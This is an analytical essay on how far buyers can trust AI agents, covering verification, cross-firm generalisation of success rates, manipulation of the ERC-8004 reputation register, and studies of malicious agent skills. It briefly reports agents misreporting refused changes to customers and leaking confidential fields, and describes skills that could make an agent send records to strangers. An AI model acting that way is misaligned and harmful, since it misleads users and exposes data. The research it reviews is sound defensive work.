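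CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* hypothesises that such proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't. The centre aims to do this without trusted intermediaries, but the proofs in Kleppmann's outline rely on banks, trusted sensors and certification bodies. The buyer would still have to trust someone, though probably someone with a longer record than the agent. The centre has no results yet. Kleppmann writes that it is "just getting started" and plans to use prototypes to measure whether the proofs help agents reach agreement. If they do, a supplier might one day attach proof of the order and delivery to an invoice, which would make the agent's match much easier to check.

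### Objections and replies

Many tasks take a lot of work to check. To check an agent's review of a contract, a lawyer has to read the contract, which is most of the work of reviewing it. A firm could have a lawyer re-review one contract in ten and fine the provider for each serious omission. By Alves and colleagues' formula, the fine would have to be more than nine times what the provider gains by being careless. A fine that large could deter carelessness, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes by a provider that is already doing its best. It would also be hard to enforce when two lawyers disagree about whether an omission was serious.

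Some harm is irreversible or has no clear price. Alves and colleagues consider verification most valuable when an agent's output triggers an irreversible action, such as a trade. Yet their system accepts results first and checks them only if someone challenges them, so the action would have to wait until the challenge period ended. The manufacturer could reasonably hold bank transfers for a day, but waiting can't undo a leak of suppliers' bank details, and nobody knows how large a deposit would make up for one. An agent that matches invoices doesn't need those details and shouldn't have access to them, but an agent that summarises medical records has to read them.

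Validators may also need reputations. EigenAI's security depends on the honesty of validators who hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. Under its voting rule, just over a third of a committee could make an honest provider lose its deposit. *VeriLLM* (2025), another design for checking model outputs, points out that validators can save effort by approving everything, since most results are honest. Shang and colleagues leave collusion and the incentives of challengers as open problems. ERC-8004's unfinished validation registry would face the same difficulty, since a recorded check is only as reliable as the validator who made it.

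The problem of trusting validators can be partly solved. *VeriLLM* makes validators commit to values from inside the model's computation and penalises those whose values are inconsistent. A customer could also plant results known to be wrong, which would soon expose a validator who approves everything. Validators are easier to judge than agents because they do one narrow job repeatedly for many customers. They would still need track records, but the records of a few validators could replace those of many agents.

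### Which tasks still need a track record

An organisation doesn't need an agent's track record when its own checks catch every failure before it does harm, or when it can tolerate losing everything the agent can access. For other work, checks and limits only reduce how much the track record matters.

| Task | Check or limit | Need for a track record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing matches for invoices with order numbers | Fixed rules applied before payment | None, if the rules catch every wrong match |
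| Running a named model on the customer's data | Re-execution, attestation or cryptographic proof | None, if the customer wants only that model's output |
| Buying cheap services | A small total budget | None, if the firm can afford to lose the budget |
| Releasing payments to suppliers | Daily cap and a delay | Reduced, because repeated losses below the cap can add up |
| Reviewing contracts | Expert review of a sample | Reduced slightly |
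| Working with confidential records | Restricted access | Reduced only for records the agent doesn't need |

The manufacturer's invoices belong in more than one row. If 30 of its 600 monthly invoices have no order number, the fixed rules can check the other 570, and the agent's record matters mainly for those 30.

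## Does success in one organisation predict success in another?

For the 30 invoices a month that its fixed rules can't check, the manufacturer still has to decide what the first firm's 980 successes are worth. That depends on how much of the success came from the agent and how much from the tasks, tools, data and users around it. One way to make the question precise is to write an agent's success rate at a firm as a sum:

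success rate = overall average + agent effect + firm effect + pairing effect + chance

The agent effect is how far above or below average the agent performs across all firms. The firm effect is how easy or hard the firm's work is for every agent. The pairing effect is particular to one agent at one firm, as when an agent that reads scans badly works for a firm that receives many. Chance includes luck in which tasks were sampled and differences between repeated runs.

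A record from one firm combines all of these. Suppose agent A succeeds 98% of the time at the first firm and agent B 94%. If the manufacturer's invoices are harder and lower every agent's success rate by eight points, the agents will get 90% and 86% there. The outside scores would be too high, but the manufacturer would still pick the better agent. A large pairing effect could reverse the order, so that the outside records favoured the worse agent.

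### Evidence from real organisations

No published study appears to have tested one agent version on matched tasks at several organisations. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 20 systems with real users, 14 of them in full production, but it selected them for variety, so they can't show how one agent performs at different organisations.

The nearest field evidence comes from software development, where coding agents submit proposed changes (pull requests) to many projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision in 392 public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. After he adjusted for the change, the agent and the project's observable features, differences between projects accounted for 39% of the remaining variation. In 280 projects with enough pull requests from both agents and people,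 the variance between projects in waiting time was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's.

The 39% is the same kind of correlation as the 0.05 used earlier, which made the first firm's record worth about 20 independent results. A correlation of 0.39 would make the record worth fewer than three. That is probably much too pessimistic for invoices, because waiting time depends heavily on a project's staff and habits. Russo found a similar pattern for rejections, but neither waiting times nor rejections show whether the agent's code was correct, and the projects didn't receive matched tasks.

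Whether an agent's work is accepted also depends on who is reviewing it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. Projects that had previously accepted at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had accepted more than 90% accepted 84%. A project's past acceptance rate mattered more than any measured property of the fix. If a vendor counts approvals as successes, its success count partly measures how readily the customer approves things.

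Studies of coding agents disagree about whether the agent or the task matters more. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 84% of pull requests for routine upkeep were accepted, against 55% for performance work, a gap larger than the differences between agents on most types of task. It reported overall acceptance rates of 78% for OpenAI Codex and 68% for GitHub Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reported 83% and 45%, with Codex ahead on most types of task. Codex's lead was 10 points in the first study and 38 in the second, which suggests that the results depend a lot on which pull requests a study includes and how it averages them.

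### The same task with different files

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) held the agent and the task fixed and changed only which files the agent could see. It tested three agents on eight tasks based on real events, inside one simulated pharmaceutical company built from a real company's documents. In half of the 192 runs, the agent could see everything that the employee in that job could see, which was 775 files for some jobs. In the other half, it could see only the files that an expert had chosen for the task, typically about nine.

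The agents met 68.0% of the marking criteria when given all the files and 76.7% when given the chosen ones. Most of the trouble was in finding the evidence. Agents read the evidence they needed for 73% of the criteria with all the files and 90% with the chosen ones. Once they had read the evidence, they did about equally well in both settings.

The first firm may have done some of this choosing for the invoice agent. If its software attached a short list of possible orders to each invoice, but the manufacturer expects the agent to search the whole order book, the success rate could fall even though the invoices are no harder to match. Small differences in preparation matter too. Replacing one expert's files with another's for the same task changed the score by 6.6 points on average, a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. These results come from eight tasks at one company, and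 the 95% interval for the main effect runs from 1 to almost 16 points.

### Different kinds of work

Benchmarks with several business settings show larger differences, although the tasks change along with the setting. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), agents handle simulated customer-service requests. GPT-4.1 succeeded at 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at 49% of telecom tasks and about the same share of airline tasks, so it was ahead of GPT-4.1 on telecom and behind it on airline. These are old models, and newer ones score higher on many benchmarks, but this kind of pairing effect would mislead a buyer.

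The telecom tasks also show how much users can matter. In the standard version, the agent has to guide a simulated customer who carries out some of the steps. When the agent could do everything itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and another model, o4-mini, scored 25 points higher. An invoice agent's success may similarly depend on how well its users respond when it needs them to look things up.

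More recent models show the same unevenness in their behaviour. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 models on 41 tasks in simulated companies and counted violations, such as telling a customer about a change that the system had refused. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both committed violations in 22% of their runs. On refunds and orders, Astra had none in 18 runs and Opus had 12 in 18. On confidential fields and planted documents, Astra had 12 in 36 and Opus had 3 in 36. A company that compared only their overall rates would miss the very large difference in refund work.

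Language and local products may matter as well. *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (2026) had two web-browsing agents compare the sugar content of products from their pictures. Both were right 89% of the time on products from Australia, the United States and Kazakhstan. On Swedish products they were right 57% and 62% of the time, not far from guessing. Each agent had only 21 trials in Sweden, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but good results in the other countries didn't guarantee good results there.

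Even within one company's software, an agent with a good average success rate can do badly on some types of task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on tasks in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage internal requests. Each type of task came in ten versions with different records and values. The best-documented agent succeeded 78.7% of the time and handled all ten versions for 40.6% of the task types. If it had the same 78.7% chance on every version of every type, it would have managed all ten for only about 9% of types. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain types, much as different agents were best at different apps in AppWorld. Two firms could use the same agent and software and see very different success rates because they need it for different types of task.

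### The same model with different software around it

When a skill is copied as a package, the manufacturer may run it on a different model and scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of such changes in 21,730 runs covering nine models, nine benchmarks and several scaffolds. On a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another.

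Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data with results from 13 other benchmarks. They estimated reliability, which is how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone, because a model's position often depended on its scaffold. So a record is much better evidence about the complete agent that earned it than about the model inside. However, the high figures apply to new tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's, not to new organisations.

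Hardy and colleagues also calculated what more data would achieve. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. The same reasoning works with firms in place of benchmarks. If every agent works at the same m firms, on n tasks in total:

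reliability of the ranking = A / (A + P/m + C/n)

A is the variance of the agent effects, P is the variance of the pairing effects, and C is the variance due to chance on a single task. The firm effect drops out because it is the same for every agent. If A and P are equal, a ranking based on one firm's results can't have a reliability above 0.5, even after a million tasks. Using results from ten firms would raise the limit to 0.91. A buyer should usually prefer 100 results from each of ten customers to 1,000 results from one customer.

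### Repeated runs of one task

Some of the differences in an agent's results between firms are due to chance, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried the same human-resources task three times from the same starting point, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this systematically. They ran 15 models five times per task on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at one task, their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of:

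(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency on that task, and an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. All the models had low consistency. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

An agent's consistency affects how well its success at one organisation predicts its success at another. Suppose a manufacturer tests two agents on its invoices, and both process 80% correctly. One always succeeds on the same 80% and fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance on every invoice. The consistent agent's success rate could change a lot at a firm with a different mix of invoices, while the inconsistent agent's would stay near 80%. But the consistent agent is easier to manage, because the manufacturer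 can find out which invoices it gets wrong and send those to a clerk.

Rabanser and colleagues also made small changes to the agents' surroundings. Renaming fields, reordering data and changing date formats made little difference to most models. This is mildly encouraging for a firm with a different accounting system, though Rabanser and colleagues caution that real environments can differ in many other ways. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning mattered much more for some models than for others. This suggests that the manufacturer should start from the first firm's instructions and change only the rules that differ.

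Chance also makes small gaps hard to interpret. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that telling coding agents apart on one model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. If the invoice agent gets 29 of its first 30 invoices right and a rival gets 28, the manufacturer has learned almost nothing about which is better.

### Rankings often hold better than scores

A buyer choosing between agents may need only their ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared predictions of scores and of rankings across eight benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for scaffolds that the prediction method had not seen. Predictions of scores got much worse, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest test but only 65% when the scaffold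 was new. In WorkWorlds, too, the three agents finished in the same overall order with either set of files, although the gap between the top two shrank from 14 points to 8 and the best agent changed in three of the eight tasks.

Agents' rankings are less stable when the tasks vary more. *NetConfArena* (2026) found broadly stable rankings across different network-configuration tasks, which are fairly similar. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), an analysis of six very different benchmarks by Bandel and colleagues found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. With a correlation of 0.32, the best agent on one benchmark could easily be mediocre on another.

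Whether success in one organisation predicts success in another also depends on what is measured. *Read and Ignore* (2026) observed ten models first in a bare test environment and then in four public-service scenarios. Rankings by how often the models produced something had a correlation of 0.79 between the two settings, but rankings by how often they read the available records had a correlation of only 0.19. An invoice agent has to read the order and delivery records before it proposes a match, so its success at finishing tasks elsewhere may be weak evidence that it will read those records at the manufacturer.

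This evidence supports using outside records to shortlist agents whose earlier work was similar. It gives much less support to using a figure such as 98% from another organisation to decide whether an agent may release payments.

### Sepsis models in hospitals

Hospitals have faced this problem for longer, with software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers began publishing disappointing results for hospitalised patients in 2021. They measured the model's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of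 Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the same model was worse than chance in one test and useful in another.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all done so. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

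| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, so their ranking held. But the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its best result was higher than the new version's 0.82 at Michigan. A hospital that compared the old version's results from one site with the new version's from another could have chosen the worse product. The manufacturer runs the same risk if two vendors bring figures from different customers.

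The thresholds varied even more than the AUROC. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed many of the cases it caught at 14. An agent that passes uncertain invoices to a clerk has a similar threshold, and one that works at the first firm may send the clerk too many or too few invoices at the manufacturer.

Some of the variation came from local practice. The model works poorly in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, which made the model's performance look more consistent than it turned out to be.

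Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients, and note that many hospitals adopt such tools without local testing. Under a related proposal, called recurring local validation, hospitals would repeat these tests at intervals instead of relying on a single test done elsewhere.

Sepsis alerts and agents are similar in some respects. The performance of both depends on the mix of cases, on which data arrive in time and on local habits. Both can also affect the evidence used to judge them. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that then count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. Similarly, a clerk who sees the agent's proposed match first may be too ready to agree with it.

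A sepsis model calculates a score from fixed kinds of data, while an agent can read the manufacturer's rules, search for a missing order or ask a question. This flexibility may help the agent adapt to a new firm, but it also gives it more ways to go wrong. Success may also be harder to compare between firms, because they may not agree on what counts as a correct match, whereas Wong and colleagues could apply one definition of sepsis everywhere. The sepsis results are a strong reason to test agents locally, but the manufacturer can't use them to predict how much an agent's performance will drop.

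### A study that would settle the matter

A direct study would run fixed versions of three invoice agents at each of 20 firms. Each firm would load the same 200 test invoices, with their orders and matching rules, into a copy of its accounting system. With identical invoices and rules, differences between firms would come from their tools and setup. Each firm would then add 600 of its own invoices, matched between firms as closely as possible by format, currency and whether they have an order number. These would show how much the remaining differences in documents, suppliers and rules matter. Repeating a sample of the invoices several times would measure how much results vary by chance.

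People who don't know which agent proposed a match should judge whether it is correct, using one definition of success. Their answer for each invoice could be used to score all three agents. Checking a firm's own 600 invoices at three minutes each would take 30 hours, or 600 hours across the 20 firms. That is a serious expense, but a vendor with 20 willing customers could manage it. Hua and Lian needed about 110 hours of experts' time and $18,000 for eight complicated tasks at one company.

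The number of firms matters more than the number of invoices. For an agent with a 98% success rate, chance would typically move the result on 600 invoices by about 0.6 points. Suppose the study found a standard deviation of three points among ten firms, which is about what the earlier correlation of 0.05 implies. The 95% interval for that standard deviation would run from roughly 2.1 to 5.5 points, or from 2.3 to 4.4 with 20 firms. These intervals assume that success rates follow a bell curve across firms, so they are only a rough guide when rates are near 100%.

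The results would replace the guess of 0.05 with a measurement. If the agents ranked in the same order at almost every firm but their success rates differed, buyers could use outside records to choose an agent and a short local trial to decide what it may do. If the order changed from firm to firm, a record like 980 in 1,000 would be little use even for shortlisting.

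## Can public ratings and success counts be believed?

An outside record can help the manufacturer shortlist agents only if its results are real and reasonably complete. The first firm may have counted its 980 successes honestly, but a buyer will often find such figures in a public register or marketplace, where anyone can submit them under any name.

### The price of free identities

Whitewashing means returning under a new identity to escape a bad history. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed it with a game in which players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see what a player has done under its current name, but changing names is free. Players also occasionally cheat by mistake.

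They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first. They also proved that, in a large population, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. If newcomers did as well as established players, a player could cheat, change its name and lose nothing. Treating newcomers well only while nobody has cheated recently wouldn't spare them in a large community, because with many players making occasional mistakes, somebody always has. A player that starts again under a new name therefore has to lose roughly as much as it can gain by cheating once.

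Suppose a provider could gain $2,000 by cheating a customer who sends it 600 invoices a month. Established agents earn $1 an invoice and newcomers earn $0.50, so starting again as a newcomer costs the provider $300 a month. The lower rate would have to last about seven months to make cheating unprofitable. The market could instead charge a $2,000 entry fee and trust newcomers from the start. Honest newcomers pay either way, and the fee would keep out a small supplier that expected to earn only $1,500.

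Friedman and Resnick also considered identities that are free but irreplaceable. An issuer would give each person only one, using encryption so that nobody could tell whose it was. This would remove the need to treat newcomers badly, but someone would have to check that nobody collected a second identity.

### Why no neutral formula can exclude false identities

A whitewasher uses identities one after another, while a Sybil attacker uses many at once. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, asked whether a scoring formula could make the extra identities useless. They called a formula symmetric if, like a plain average, it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and how highly, so that swapping participants' names changes nothing. They proved that no symmetric formula is Sybil-proof, except for trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

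The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose there are 50 agents, agent X has the best score, and a fraudster owns one of the others. The fraudster creates a false identity for every agent and repeats every rating among the false identities. The two groups now have exactly the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric formula gives both groups the same scores, and X's copy ties with X. The fraudster, who used to rank below X, now controls an agent that ranks level with it. No symmetric formula can prevent this, however elaborate.

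An asymmetric formula starts from particular participants the reader already trusts. None of them has rated anyone in the copied group, so the copies get no credit. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted participants, and AgentValve's limit on the money at risk works for a similar reason. But asymmetry isn't enough if a trusted participant has rated the fraudsters well, as in the earlier EigenTrust example.

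Dates can also break the symmetry, because the copies are newer than the originals. But a formula that favours older identities disadvantages every honest newcomer, the problem Friedman and Resnick described.

### What the ERC-8004 register contains

ERC-8004 leaves scoring to its readers, who can in principle choose raters they trust. Xiong and colleagues examined the records available to those readers on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data cover 173,473 agents, from the register's launch on each blockchain to 13 May 2026.

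| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
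| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A declared service may not work, so the share of usable agents may be even lower than the second row suggests. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no address for a registration file. Neither did 41% of the rated agents on Base, so reviewers were scoring thousands of agents that nobody could contact through the register.

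The ratings are hard to combine. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, the middle half of the values ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers used a 0 to 5 scale and others used 0 to 100. On Base, 764 values were above 100, nearly all of them revenue figures. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning, even if every reviewer was honest.

Xiong and colleagues looked for evidence that each reviewer had dealt with the agent. They counted a record as having some evidence if its separate file cited a payment or a task, and almost none did. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs, uses. These reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the other 94% may have been customers who paid another way, such as by bank transfer. But ERC-8004's designers intended it to work alongside x402, so such a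 low figure is a bad sign.

Excluding the flagged reviewers would leave fewer than 500 across the three blockchains. A manufacturer is unlikely to find ten honest firms from its own industry among them.

### How the shared-funder test could flag innocent reviewers

A reviewer needs a little of a blockchain's currency to pay the transaction fee for writing a record on it, so somebody has to send the first amount to each new address. Xiong and colleagues identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's own first funder, and so on back to a common source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even if it had funded them on different blockchains. They left out funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because these are often shared infrastructure.

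Sharing a source of funds can be weak evidence of coordination. A currency exchange may send thousands of unrelated customers their first funds from one ordinary address, and the stated rule makes no exception for exchanges. A company may also fund its employees' addresses, and a marketplace may fund those of its new users. Tracing funds back several steps makes innocent matches more likely, because one large funder near the start of a chain connects everyone after it. Xiong and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate. The test can also miss a group whose members got their funds from unconnected sources.

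The behaviour of the largest groups is much harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, about three-quarters of that blockchain's feedback. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they wrote 6,295 records on their busiest day. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 addresses to one operator. Each address had given ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction.

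Even clear coordination doesn't prove that the ratings were dishonest. A monitoring company that tested agents automatically from 20 addresses would look much like the group on BNB Smart Chain. Removing the flagged reviewers' feedback there typically raised scores by 9 points for agents that still had other feedback, so the flagged reviewers had lowered them. On Ethereum, scores fell by 11 points, and by 16 for agents with a valid file and a declared service. That looks more like deliberate promotion of agents that someone might hire. A careful reader would count each group as a single rater, because addresses under one operator provide only one opinion, whether or not the operator is honest.

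The payment evidence is also ambiguous. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the 770 records that cited a payment, the same share as for records with no evidence. They attribute this to nobody verifying the payment field, which lets anyone enter anything. But they report that 669 of the records cited payments that really took place, almost all through one marketplace's escrow contract, so at least 612 of the flagged records must refer to real payments. Reviewers may have copied references to other people's payments, owners may have paid their own agents, or the test may have wrongly flagged genuine customers. Xiong and colleagues could not reliably link payments to particular agents, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

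### How little it costs to change a score

Suppose an agent has five ratings with an average of 85, and buyers consider only agents that score at least 90. If the scale stops at 100, the number of top ratings needed to reach the threshold is:

ratings needed = number of existing ratings × (threshold − current average) / (100 − threshold), rounded up

An agent with five ratings averaging 85 needs three more ratings of 100 to raise its average to at least 90. Its average would then be 725/8, or 90.6. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 would need 50 more ratings of 100. Most agents on the register have only a few ratings, and on all three blockchains the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90.

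The median cost of that one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, 1,000 invented records would cost $2.70. The manufacturer would need about seven weeks to put 1,000 real invoices through an agent.

For agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median total received was $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what a false rating could earn, but even a very small chance of one extra sale would be worth more than the quarter of a cent a rating costs.

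These calculations assume that the reader takes a plain average of all ratings. The average is even easier to manipulate if rating values have no limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single extreme value could have brought that average down to zero. Using the median would prevent this, but someone could still control the median by adding about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. For an agent with 1,000 honest ratings, that again costs about $2.70 on Base.

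If the scores measured an agent's quality, an agent with a good score on one blockchain would be likely to have a good score on another. Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither differs significantly from zero, although with only 28 agents the true correlation between Ethereum and Base scores could be as high as about 0.5. Nearly all the scores on BNB Smart Chain were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores, and reviewers on different blockchains often rated different qualities. The results show that a score on one blockchain is a poor guide to the score on another, but not that the agents performed differently.

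### Changes that would make the register more useful

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004. They would add a standard test of whether an agent is active and hide agents that fail it. A list of approved tags would give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and the contract would reject values outside the range. They would also add one standard tag for an overall rating. These changes would take little effort and make honest ratings much easier to compare.

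Xiong and colleagues propose that the default summary use a median or trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had written 1,181 records about a single agent. By the arithmetic above, neither measure helps much against someone who can create reviewers freely, so they also propose limiting the combined contribution of reviewers funded by the same source. They would extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address that shares a source of funds with the owner.

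Limiting the combined influence of raters who share a funder suits the evidence better than deleting flagged feedback. If the test wrongly groups 50 customers of an exchange, a limit still lets them count together as one rater. This would be unfair to them, but much less so than ignoring their feedback.

Finally, every record would have to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify, and more influential feedback would cost more to give. A reviewer might put down a deposit and lose it after a successful dispute, or reviews might be weighted by how much the reviewer had paid the agent. Any such cost would also discourage honest customers, who already tend not to leave feedback. Weighting by payment would give a large customer more influence than a small one, even if the small one checked its results more carefully. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these changes.

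### How many skills are malicious?

Skills are also shared on public marketplaces, where a false reputation can do more damage. An agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access it already has, so a bad invoice skill could match supplier records wrongly and also send them to a stranger.

Estimates of how many skills are unsafe vary widely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% and patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2%. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills, mainly from the marketplace ClawHub. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.4% of these had a critical problem and that manual checks confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious.

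Two later studies also reported very different rates of malice. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026, and its models classified 5.4% as malicious or suspicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned about 134,000 skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about one in 1,000.

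Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues count careless habits as vulnerabilities, such as relying on other software without specifying an exact version. Pandey and colleagues found this habit in 2,830 of their 6,309 listings, so counting it would by itself make 45% of them vulnerable. Tools for attacking computer systems are also disputed, because a security tester may want one and it may pose no danger to the person who installs it. Such tools made up about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat in Pandey and colleagues' study. Including them would raise Etteib and colleagues' total from 131 to 211.

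A confirmed count is also a minimum, because it includes only skills that a scanner flagged and a person then checked. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to flag few skills, and people reviewed 359 of them. Snyk's team didn't have time to review everything its scanners had flagged.

The rate also depends on the marketplace and month chosen. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, cite a Cisco report that one campaign planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of all skills there. A study that collected its skills before the campaign, or after a clean-up, would find a very different rate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted copies under different names separately, so one attacker with many copies could raise their total considerably. Liu and colleagues had to leave out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, some of which may have disappeared because someone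 found them to be malicious.

Scanners disagree even on the same skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. A marketplace could therefore report that 31% or 0.1% of its skills are flagged, depending on how many scanners have to agree.

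Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most alarms were false because scanners check a skill without the project around it. A deployment skill that runs commands and reads passwords may be normal in a project for managing servers. They used a language model to compare each of a sample of 2,887 flagged skills with its project, and only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

That figure probably understates the danger. A skill remained suspicious only if it fit a project that itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in an ordinary project could pass. An attacker can also write a convincing project around a skill. The sample left out ClawHub, the source of many confirmed cases in the other studies. Two researchers checked 18 projects by hand and judged all harmless, but that result is compatible with up to about 15% of projects being harmful. The comparison does show that a scanner's alarm is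 a reason to look more closely at a skill, but only weak evidence that it is malicious.

### Stars and downloads

Buyers without time to inspect a skill may go by its popularity. Marketplaces that draw on the code-hosting site GitHub often show the number of stars, which users give to projects they like. Others show the number of downloads or installations.

Pandey and colleagues divided the skills they studied into three bands by popularity. On the marketplace skillsmp, the share of skills with signs of a threat was 5.8% in the band with the fewest stars, 7.4% in the middle band and 6.6% in the band with the most. On ClawHub, the share fell from 4.6% in the band with the fewest downloads to 2.9% in the middle band and 2.0% in the band with the most. Only the difference between the top and bottom bands on ClawHub was large enough to distinguish from chance. The study excluded the most popular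 skills and the unused ones, so it can't show whether threats are more or less common in either group.

Popular skills also tended to have more access. The share with at least moderate exposure, meaning they could do serious damage if something went wrong, rose from 35.5% to 42.6% across the bands on skillsmp and from 62.4% to 69.6% on ClawHub. Skills that do more probably attract more users because they are more useful, but a mistake or takeover would also do more damage.

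Holzbauer and colleagues found popularity on Skills.sh equally unhelpful for predicting whether a scanner would flag a skill. The share of skills flagged by at least one scanner was 19.3% overall, 21.4% in projects with more than 1,000 stars, and 16.2% among skills with more than 1,000 installations. Stars belong to the whole project, so a new, untested skill in a famous project starts with thousands of them.

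The best evidence that popularity indicates safety comes from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who found no critical problems among the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh. But finding none in a sample of 100 is still consistent with a critical-problem rate of up to 3%, and they compared these skills with all of ClawHub, a different marketplace. They also used the same 100 skills as examples of legitimate ones when measuring their scanners' false alarms.

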